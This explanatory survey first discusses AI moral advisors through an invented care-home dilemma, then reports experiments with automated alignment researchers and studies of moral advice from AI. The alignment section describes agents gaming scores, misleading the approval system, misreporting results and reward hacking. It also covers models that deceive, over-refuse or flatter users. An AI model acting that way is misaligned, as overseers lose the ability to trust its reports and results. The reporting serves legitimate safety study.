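The total for the care home is 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1, so the system recommends it. The numbers are invented, and a real advisor need not add up scores. Ruth chose the weights and can still refuse the advice. She may also realise from the result that she gave her promise less weight than she thinks it deserves. Berber defends this class on similar grounds, arguing that people may start to question their values when they see what those values imply in practice.

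A value-open system would ask Ruth questions without recommending a decision. If she said that her father would be safer in a home, it might ask whether residents there fall less often, and whether "safer" accounts for loneliness. It might also ask whether, when he asked for the promise, her father had imagined being unable to climb the stairs, or whether she would blame a friend who broke a similar promise. Ruth would have to find the answers herself, and by Sunday night she might understand her situation much better but still not know what to tell the hospital.

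| Class | Effect on conduct | Autonomy | Moral skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutive | Large, if the system judges better than people do | Mostly lost | Declines without practice |
| Value-driven | People act on their values more reliably, including bad values | Preserved | Could improve or decline |
| Value-open | Slow and uncertain | Preserved | Improves |

Berber concludes that no class passes all three tests, and that designs which preserve autonomy tend to be less effective. She recommends developing different tools for different users and weaknesses. Volkman and Gabriels propose a variant with several AI mentors, trained in different traditions such as Stoicism and Confucianism, that would argue with the user and perhaps with one another. Berber worries that so many viewpoints might leave people unable to decide.

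The trade-off may be milder in practice than in the pure designs, because a user can combine them. Ruth could have a single system question her about the promise on Saturday, then compare the options on Sunday using her revised weights. Savulescu and Maslen's proposal already combined questions with recommendations.

### Whose criteria, and what to do when they conflict

Giubilini and Savulescu let each user define what counts as moral, so they don't have to settle which moral theory is true. But the same system could make a committed racist more consistent. They therefore want moral experts to set some basic limits, such as never recommending killing or stealing.

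Liu and colleagues object that any such limits favour some moral views over others, and that simple rules have exceptions. A rule against racial discrimination might block advice to someone who wants to support minority-owned businesses. A rule against violence might stop the system from advising a bystander to tackle an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that such cases will arise but expect them to be rare, whereas Liu and colleagues think moral values conflict every day. Ruth's case supports the latter view, since keeping promises, protecting a parent and looking after one's children are all ordinary values.

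An advisor could handle some conflicts better by showing them to the user. Ruth cannot see from a total of 7.1 that the care home scores only 1 for her father's wishes. A list of what would be lost with each option might help her more than a recommendation, and she would not have to assign a percentage to a promise.

Ruth's weights are also unstable. She might choose them the morning after a fall, then move 15 percentage points from safety to her father's wishes after a happy Sunday with him. The care home would then score 5.9, just below the flat, which would still score 6.0. Neither set of weights is obviously the true one. The advisor could ask for her criteria again each time, as Giubilini and Savulescu allow, but her answers would still depend on the day. It would do better to tell her that a modest change in her priorities reverses the result.

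Liu and colleagues see more promise in a narrower advisor for doctors who face ethical dilemmas. Medicine has trained ethicists who could help design it, plenty of records, and four widely taught principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. The principles can still conflict, as when a patient whose mental capacity is in doubt refuses a treatment that would clearly help. Giubilini and Savulescu had pointed to IBM's Watson, which advised doctors on diagnosis and treatment, as an example of what such software could do. But Liu and colleagues report that Watson made "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations for cancer treatment and aimed only to maximise disease-free survival, whatever the patient valued, and that IBM shelved the project in 2020.

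### Unwelcome advice

An advisor might apply Ruth's criteria perfectly and still have no effect on what she does. Liu and colleagues argue that people will judge moral advice with the same biases the advice is supposed to correct. They cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI system's judgement when it agreed with their moral and political views. If Ruth is exhausted, she may accept a recommendation of the care home at once but look for faults in any other. A system that learned from the advice she accepted would then give her more advice that matched what she already believed. Liu and colleagues fear that such advisors could merely endorse their users' views, or even drive people with different views further apart.

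Choosing the advisor raises the same problem. Liu and colleagues recall Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest, he already has some idea what the priest will say, so he has partly chosen the answer by choosing the priest. People who can pick from several moral advisors could also partly choose the advice they get.

But people sometimes have good reason to reject advice that follows from their stated principles. If Ruth recoils from the recommendation, she may have described her values badly, and Giubilini and Savulescu hope that such reactions will make people reconsider their principles. It is hard to tell whether she is reacting to a badly stated principle or to self-interest. One check would be to give her the same facts about a stranger's father. If she would accept the recommendation for him, she should ask whether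 something about her own case, such as the promise, justifies a different answer.

Lara expects the Socratic assistant to meet less resistance, because people find a good argument more persuasive when they have worked it out themselves. But users must also do much more work, and he accepts that many will find the questioning unpleasant. He expects the willing ones to be those who already think an unexamined life is not worth living. These may not be the people who most need the help. Only trials with real users can show how often either kind of advice changes what people do.

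### Losing moral skill

Drivers who always follow satellite navigation tend to become worse at finding their own way. People who hand over their moral decisions might similarly lose moral skill, which philosophers call moral deskilling. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, consider this loss more serious than losing the ability to navigate. They regard moral skill as valuable in itself, so no improvement in cooking or driving could make up for losing it, whereas someone who can no longer read a map may have gained a more useful skill. They would judge an AI advisor partly by how its users manage when they have to do without it.

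Berber's defence of value-driven systems applies here too. A user who repeatedly sees what her principles imply may get better at applying them on her own. That probably depends on whether she reads the reasons or only the recommendation, and on how often she asks. Ruth will probably make this decision about her father only once, so she has little established skill to lose. A manager who consulted an advisor every day about how to treat her staff would be at much greater risk of losing hers.

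### Taking moral advice on trust

Landes and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning a fact from someone else. If it has started to rain, Rahij can tell Sonja, in which case she defers to him, or he can point to the window so that she sees for herself. People need deference for most knowledge. For example, nobody alive can check who the last Byzantine emperor was.

They give several reasons why moral questions are different. A person can learn from an authority that an act is wrong, but she has to understand for herself why it is wrong, or she will struggle with the next case. She also owes it to her community to use her own judgement, because people who all defer may follow a misguided authority without noticing. And on many accounts of virtue, a good person acts for the right reasons, which takes practice.

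O'Neill and colleagues discuss possible exceptions. Deferring to another person might be acceptable when little is at stake, when the advice only concerns how to act on shared values, or when someone cannot resolve a hard question and reasonably expects the other person to do better. They doubt that these exceptions apply to AI, partly because people cannot hold an AI system responsible for its advice as they do one another.

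Ruth can at least trust the advisor's fall rates, as she would a nurse's. Even on the moral part of the question, the case against deference is limited. Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives, and by that measure Ruth gains nothing by obeying. But her father has to live with the decision whether or not she understands it. If an advisor were more reliable than she is, her father could be worse off because she insisted on working things out alone. So the objection bears more on whether the advisor makes Ruth a better person than on what she should do by Monday.

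Landes and colleagues want "inspiration machines", which help people to think, instead of "authority machines", which are meant to be followed. Phrasing everything as a question would not be enough, because a diner can take "are you sure you want the steak?" as an order and can treat a flat assertion as something to think about. A source of inspiration also doesn't have to be reliable. In one of their examples, Rahij keeps joking that Sonja has botched her statistics, which leads her to discover that she has. But designers would have to find some middle ground, because people will ignore a machine they regard as a joke and obey one they regard as an expert.

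They favour the Socratic assistant and iSAGE, a proposed language model that would learn a person's ethical views from her past decisions and help her notice how her values have changed.

### From one person to a family

Ruth's brother Daniel lives abroad and consults an advisor of his own. He gives 20 per cent to safety, 60 to their father's wishes and 20 to the effect on the family. Their father, if anyone asked him, would give 10, 80 and 10. With the same scores for each option, their totals are:

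| Option | Ruth | Daniel | Father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | 7.1 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| His own home, with visiting carers | 4.8 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| A flat with nurses on call | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Daniel's advisor recommends that their father stay at home. Both advisors have worked as intended, but the brother and sister still disagree, and each now has a machine's recommendation to support their view. Socratic questioning might resolve any disagreement that comes from mistakes of fact or logic, but Lara accepts that several irreconcilable positions can remain afterward.

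Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that people could share an advisor with a partner or close friends, so that it considered their values in decisions that affect them. It could remind Ruth of what matters to Daniel, but she would still decide how much that counted. A system for the whole family would need a rule for combining their totals. If it added Ruth's and Daniel's totals, it would choose the flat, with 12.0, against 11.8 for their father's own home and 11.1 for the care home, although neither advisor had recommended the flat. If it included their father's total, it would choose his own home, with 19.8, against 18.0 for the flat. If it chose the option whose lowest individual total was highest, so that nobody did too badly, it would choose the flat again.

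The facts and everyone's values are the same throughout. The family would have to agree on who counts and which rule to use before the system could settle anything, or treat its result as a suggestion to discuss. Adding the totals also assumes that a 7 from Ruth means as much as a 7 from Daniel, which their answers don't establish.

A group system would also have to cope with people who misstate their values to get their way. If only the brother and sister count and Daniel claims to care about nothing except their father's wishes, their father's own home scores 13.8 and the flat 12.0. Ruth might hold back her views for other reasons. O'Neill and colleagues warn that records of people's moral views would interest landlords, employers and divorce lawyers, and Ruth may not want Daniel to learn that she resents the visits. Finally, the agreement has to last. If the flat is expensive and the mediator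 never asked who would pay, the siblings will end up arguing about it later.

### What each design demands of the AI

Every design needs accurate facts. Ruth can check some of them herself, such as the fees and whether a room is free, but an omission is harder to notice. Even if everything an advisor tells her is true, she could still make a poor choice because it never mentioned the flat.

A substitutive system has the most demanding requirements because its values also have to be right. Its designers would have to decide which values to encode, and Ruth could not use her own values to check the system, because it is supposed to improve on them.

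A value-driven system has to use Ruth's criteria faithfully, which is a limited form of intent alignment. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that a user could ever confirm that it does. Many people's choices go into the design, and even the order in which a system lists the options can affect what she picks. Testers could easily catch some faults. For example, they could raise the weight on safety and see whether safer options moved up the list, or swap the names of two care homes and see whether the ranking changed when it shouldn't. It would be harder to find out whether the system's measure of safety matched what Ruth meant by the word.

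A value-open system doesn't need a fixed list of the user's values, but it has to question the user without steering them. As safeguards, Lara proposes that the assistant should deal only with reasoning, should not look like a person or an animal, and should not imitate the user's emotions to win their trust. He sees little danger in letting it learn from experience which methods work, because it aims only at better arguments. That seems too relaxed, because if it learned from how often users revised their views, it could start asking questions that unsettle people as well as questions that expose mistakes.

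The choice of questions can also steer Ruth, much as a selection of persuasive arguments can distort reflection. If the assistant asks her ten questions about her promise and one about her children, they push her towards keeping her father at home, even if each question is fair. Researchers could look for this by recruiting people who start on opposite sides of a moral question and counting how many on each side change their minds. A lopsided result would be a reason to examine the assistant's questions, but it would not prove that the assistant had steered anyone, since one side may have had better arguments.

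## Experiments with AI agents as alignment researchers

Jan Leike's plan to have AI systems speed up alignment research was hard to test until agents could run experiments for days at a time. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu, Leike and two colleagues published a trial, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave a team of agents an alignment problem with a numerical score to work on. They call the agents automated alignment researchers (AARs) because each one proposes, runs and analyses its own experiments with little human direction. A larger study followed in August.

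In both studies the agents scored higher than people had. When a different group gave agents research questions that came without a score, the agents failed.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to train AI systems that understand a task better than they do. Wen and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, with a weak AI model in place of the people. The weak model labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels. If the stronger model only copies the weak one, it also copies its mistakes. Ideally it would work out what the labels have in common and use its own knowledge to do better than the weak model.

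In the main task, a model predicts which of two chat answers people preferred. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion weights, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. Both are small enough that a training run takes under two hours.

The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of the answers right and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student at 64.6 per cent has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, which is a PGR of 0.23. A student at 79.4 per cent has a PGR of 0.97.

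Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. Each agent had an isolated workspace but shared its findings and code with the others. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. Two people who work eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The two people also tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could try anything. The agents could also have a server score their predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues accept that this let the agents use the test questions to choose between methods, so part of the 0.97 may come from picking methods that happened to suit those questions.

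### What the agents found and where it worked

One of the simplest methods, MDL Curriculum, had a PGR of 0.68. It uses the teacher's confidence to decide what the student learns first:

1. The teacher labels every example and records how confident it is in each label.
2. The student trains on the half of the examples with the most confident labels, going through them twice.
3. The same student then goes through all the examples three times, making smaller adjustments to its weights.

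Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time overall, but 70 per cent of the time on the half of the labels it is more confident about and 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss, on the rest. A student that starts with the confident half sees fewer wrong labels while it learns the basic pattern. Its later adjustments are smaller, so it is less likely to lose that pattern when it trains on the unreliable labels.

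Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's view that judging an alignment idea is easier than coming up with one, at least when the idea comes with a score. Wen and colleagues expect methods to become harder to verify if people reward agents only for results.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested whether two of the methods also worked on checking answers to maths problems and checking computer code. The researchers adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths but only 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

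The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gave this failure as much prominence as the original success. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, though the one Wen and colleagues identify had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. That method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example, then uses the strong model's first guess to correct doubtful labels. Sonnet 4's guesses were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they asked for the guesses poorly, since they only had the model choose between "A" and "B". One failed attempt doesn't show that the agents' methods never work on large models, but it is a good reason not to assume they do.

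### Repairing ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more practical job, which was to retrain a model so that it misbehaves less. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief;
- jailbreaks, in which a model complies with a harmful request in disguise;
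- prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing;
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support;
- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not make up the reasoning afterwards. Another copy of Claude inspected the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or on a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, a separate program scored the model, and the agent started again.

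For example, Gemma-2-2B correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but may say something else if a user offers a tip for an answer they like or asks it to continue a document that names Sydney as the capital. The agents' best method trains the model to give the same answer under pressure as it does without it. A model trained only on false statements might learn to contradict everything, so the method also uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true, and trains the model to accept the true statement and correct the false one. The method closed 82 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

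Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap they closed on each. For three tests, that is the cube root of the product of the three shares. Chen and colleagues chose this measure so that agents could not succeed by improving one test and neglecting the others. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on the third, the ordinary average is 60 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. If it closes half the gap on all three, both averages are 50 per cent.

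In a further experiment, gains on one test mostly did not carry over to others. One team tried to improve the model's results on a single prompt-injection test, and its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap there. On two other tests it closed 2.0 and −11.9 per cent, the negative figure meaning that the model did worse than before. Three more teams, each working on a single jailbreak test, also improved results on their own test but made almost no difference, on average, on the others.

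### How well the repairs held up

In the main runs, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then used a test that the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten tests. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

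These tests are better measures than the April study's original score, but they were still fairly similar to what the agents had practised on. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose unseen tests that involved the same mechanism as the practice tasks. For instance, they regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so a repair for one did not have to work on the other. For power seeking, the unseen test used new games from a benchmark the agents had already used.

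The researchers also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model generates situations that might provoke misbehaviour and a judge rates the target model's worst behaviour. The repaired models did better on almost every failure. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on a scale where lower is safer. The winning method lowered this to 5.7, but a mid-ranked method did about as well, at 5.4. Beyond a certain point, higher scores on the agents' own tests may have added little real safety, though Chen and colleagues checked too few methods to be sure.

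Making a model safer can make it less useful. The check on general abilities could rule out a collapse, but it would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Models followed instructions less well after the repairs for all ten failures, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All of these repairs passed the check.

Chen and colleagues gave 12 agents a week to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights, and added a stricter check on the results. The highest-scoring version was safer than the eventual winner on nine of the ten kinds, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 refused too much. An agent trying only to improve a safety score would probably have chosen one of those 69.

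The August version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is closer to what the experiments support.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use.

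They don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea and never saw how it did, so they could not fix a bad setting or try again. The agents could, and often did. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, though some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. If all 150 methods truly closed 30 per cent of the gap, and measurement error had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the best measured result would be about 43 per cent on average. The unseen tests provide some protection, because a method that was merely lucky would tend to do worse on them.

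For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to stick to the answers it gives when not under pressure. The agents' advantage may therefore have come less from better ideas than from the ability to test many versions of them. Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. They add that the participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since people at leading laboratories may have more time and resources.

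### A trial on a stronger model

In most of these experiments, a powerful AI system improved much weaker ones. The chain of AI generations described earlier requires weaker systems to improve stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Over about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65 per cent on the researchers' alignment score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

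That is impressive for so little data, but the early version the agent started from had already had some training on alignment-related examples. The agent also used Petri to choose between its attempts, and the final score came from Petri too, so this trial lacked the independent check Petri had provided in the main experiments. The score covers only ten failures and does not measure whatever else Anthropic's full training achieves. The researchers also did not find out whether the improvement would survive a long period of further training on other tasks.

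The difference in ability was small too. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early version of Opus 4.8 scored 158. The trial is evidence that a model can help align another about as capable as itself. A long chain would need this help to keep working as the models became harder for people to check.

### Whether human direction helped

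In the April study, each of the nine agents started from a different and deliberately vague suggestion. One suggestion was to use interpretability tools, which reveal something about a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight. A team of nine agents without suggestions soon settled on a few similar ideas. Its score was still almost three times the human baseline, but well below 0.97.

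The August study found no such benefit. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. The researchers then gave some teams five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, one for each agent. Those teams began with a wider range of methods, but the difference disappeared after about 20 attempts. Teams without any human ideas finished with the highest average score, though the margin was too small to mean much.

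These results conflict less than they seem to. The April suggestions pointed to a general area, whereas the August ideas were complete methods that the agents had to implement faithfully before changing them. Wen and colleagues had also found that agents did much worse with detailed ideas that Claude wrote in advance than with vague directions, and that a fixed workflow held them back. In August, even the agents that weren't given a human idea began by reading a survey of human research. Chen and colleagues therefore say the experiment tests only whether it matters who picks the direction, not whether human ideas help.

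It is still unclear whether variety helps. The April team that explored more approaches did better, but in August the range of methods had no clear relation to the score. The tasks and models were different, and the April comparison had only one team of each kind, so chance may have played a part. A better test would have several teams work on both tasks, some with vague directions and some with detailed ones.

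People also gave the agents more direction than either comparison measures. They chose the problems, built the tests and decided what counted as cheating. When agents have to create a benchmark themselves, these choices become part of the task. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still played a pivotal role in such work, particularly in coming up with ideas.

Advice may also be more useful once there are results to look at. In *RSI-Master* (2026), a human expert reviewed an agent's experiments partway through an attempt to improve a model's maths, then advised the agent on what to try next. The best score rose from 23.33 to 26.67 per cent, while a run without the advice stayed at 23.33. The difference equals one problem in 30 and comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence. But it is evidence about a kind of help the August researchers did not test, since they gave their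 ideas only at the start.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on problems that had no numerical score. They gave an agent the main question from a research paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

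They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. Its authors include two researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data of a kind it can't handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did the research in the August study. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments.

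The authors rejected both results. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the work on personas a 2 and the work on tables a 1.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. The agents' surveys of earlier research impressed the reviewers, who thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human teams started with. The agent working on personas also made a finding that may interest alignment researchers. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave more widely. The agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

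Most of the problems arose when an idea failed. The personas agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours exploring three methods, but after some encouraging results from the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial datasets. It then spent the rest of its time arguing that no suitable detector existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap", because a few failures do not show that every approach will fail.

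AI reviewers repeatedly criticised both agents' drafts, often for the same faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications or narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both used less than half of their model budget. They also forgot some of their instructions and exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

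Kirgis and colleagues repeated the work on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software tools. This agent found a more realistic dataset but otherwise made similar mistakes. It also spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, leaving little for testing the one it chose.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. The core team acknowledges that some of its members were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team gave the agents a 24-hour extension and tried to improve the setup after pilot runs, so a deliberately unfair test is unlikely. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research. Newer models may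 do better.

Even so, the contrast with the August study is informative because the research agents used the same model. In the August study, the agents could try a method, get a score within hours and drop the method if the score was poor. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was convincing and whether to abandon an idea. Better AI reviewers might help with this, and the existing ones rejected the drafts. But both papers were bad, so this experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected good work too.

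### How often agents cheated

Some agents in both AAR studies tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues do not report how often this happened in the April study. The agents exploited accidental patterns in the data, selected lucky runs and got correct answers without doing the task. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they changed the environment to prevent them, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the affected entries.

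In August, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent used training data that imitated a test, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the system that approved the experiments. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

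At a rate of 2.4 per cent, a laboratory that tested 10,000 methods would have about 240 such attempts to catch. That rate counts only detected cheating. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined ones might be. The researchers relied on Claude models to do the research, approve it and look for cheating afterwards, so an error common to those models could pass through every stage. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that the agents it tested were not good enough at locating cheating in research.

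The risk probably depends on the task. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that cheating was about ten times as common on open-ended research tasks as on narrow technical ones. Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no significant cheating in their open-ended experiments, and were surprised by how readily the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The agents' helpers invented or misreported results in five cases, all of which the main agent caught. There were too few runs to show that cheating is rare. The agents also had less to exploit, since no automatic score decided whether the work had succeeded.

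### Which alignment work is still untested

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research, and direct work on making a particular AI system more aligned. The experiments have covered these three types very unevenly.

| Kind of work | What researchers have tested | What they have not |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Improving a training method when people supply the score | Choosing the right measure, and judging what a result implies about a much more capable system |
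| Direct work | Reducing ten known failures in open models and one early production model | Finding and fixing failures that are rare, unknown or slow to appear |
| Conceptual research | Very little, though Kirgis's agents had to frame and judge their own experiments | Deciding what to aim for, and combining evidence into an overall safety assessment |

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests agents on empirical interpretability research. In its 20 tasks, agents design experiments to find which features inside a language model correspond to particular concepts. Outside alignment, *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) tested agents on a search problem from the telecommunications industry. The agents showed promise but often needed what the study calls human "babysitting", even though people had already supplied the data, the code and a way to measure progress.

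Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published a replication of either AAR study, although the code for both is public. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reuses the April setup with two agents to study how they influence each other. It relies on stored scores, so it does not check whether the original result holds.

Even measurable failures could become much slower to work on. The August agents tested about 150 methods per failure because each method needed only half an hour of training and a short evaluation. If a failure appeared only after an AI system had worked on its own for three days, five agents each testing one method at a time would need 90 days to test 150 methods. Chen and colleagues worry that such delays could make alignment research fall behind research on making AI more capable, where progress is often easier to measure quickly.

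None of these experiments tested the danger that most concerns Bowkis and colleagues, that agents will produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment. The August study excluded hard-to-supervise tasks by design, and the mistakes in Kirgis's papers were obvious to the experts who read them. Bowkis and colleagues recommend trials with hidden errors, which would come closer to testing this danger.

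## Studies of people who take moral and political help from AI

Suppose Ruth, the daughter who has to decide by Monday whether to move her father into a care home, asks an AI system for advice, and researchers want to know whether it helped her. They could measure four outcomes:

- liking: Ruth rates the advice as useful, thoughtful or trustworthy;
- changed view: she now favours a different option;
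- changed action: she does something she would not otherwise have done, such as booking the room;
- lasting endorsement: a year later, after hearing the best objections, she still thinks the change was right.

These are easy to confuse. Ruth might like the advice because it agrees with her, or change her view and then do nothing. She might book the room and regret it for the next year. Lasting endorsement is the best evidence of her considered values. Researchers can measure liking and changed views in fifteen minutes, but they hardly ever measure lasting endorsement because they would have to find her again and question her.

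### Moral advice to individuals

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023) collected answers from it both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. They showed such answers to 767 people in the United States, who then judged a dilemma of this kind. The participants' judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them.

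That experiment measured changes in people's views. Its finding about ChatGPT applies to a version that much more capable models have since replaced, but its finding about people has held up better. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. The advice didn't influence every kind of decision, and those based on negative emotions were among the exceptions.

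Other researchers asked whether people think the advice is good. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above those of human writers on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

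These two studies measured how much participants liked the advice. Readers can find advice thoughtful because it is fluent, and most have no independent way to tell whether it is correct. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes one precaution, giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that differences in style matter less. This makes the comparison fairer, but participants in such studies still rate how useful the advice seems, without following it and reporting back.

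Newer work looks more closely at why people follow it. For his dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) ran four studies that compared advice from AI with advice from people:

| Study | What participants did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judged nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone | Advice to respect a rule, such as the rule against killing, changed choices; advice to maximise the overall benefit had little effect |
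| 2 | Judged twenty everyday dilemmas involving close or distant people | Both selfish and altruistic advice changed choices |
| 3 | Received advice from an AI system and a person at once | When the two disagreed, participants went by the content and how helpful it seemed |
| 4 | Decided, received advice, then decided again | Opposing advice often changed their minds |

In all four, AI and human advice had about the same influence. Wolff concludes that people use moral advice as a shortcut to save effort. His evidence partly supports this. Participants were more likely to revise a decision when they found the advice helpful, but people may call advice helpful because it has convinced them.

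Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate deference from reasoning. The dilemmas involved everyday choices between self-interest and helping others. In the first study, participants read advice written by a language model, which the researchers attributed either to AI or to a human philosopher. Participants trusted the philosopher more but followed both equally. In the second study, participants interacted with a real language model that had earlier given them either sensible advice or irrelevant, inappropriate advice. The quality of the earlier advice made no difference to how much they followed the model later.

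In the third study, some participants got a recommendation with good reasons, some with absurd reasons, and some with none. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons, though absurd ones may have put them off. Landes and colleagues infer that people defer case by case, as long as the answer seems good enough. This is worrying for anyone who hoped that AI advice would improve people's understanding. But a bare recommendation can prompt someone to think of reasons herself. If an advisor told Ruth only "ask him again about the promise", she might work out why on her own, and the researchers would count her as deferring.

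How much people say they trust an advisor is a poor guide to how much its advice influences them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisors more but still tended to move their judgements towards AI advice. A company whose users said in a survey that they were sceptical of its product could not conclude that the product had no effect on their moral views.

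### Advice that takes the user's side

The inconsistency of 2023 was haphazard. An AI system that tends to agree with whoever is asking is inconsistent in a more systematic way, because it may tell both people in a quarrel that they are right.

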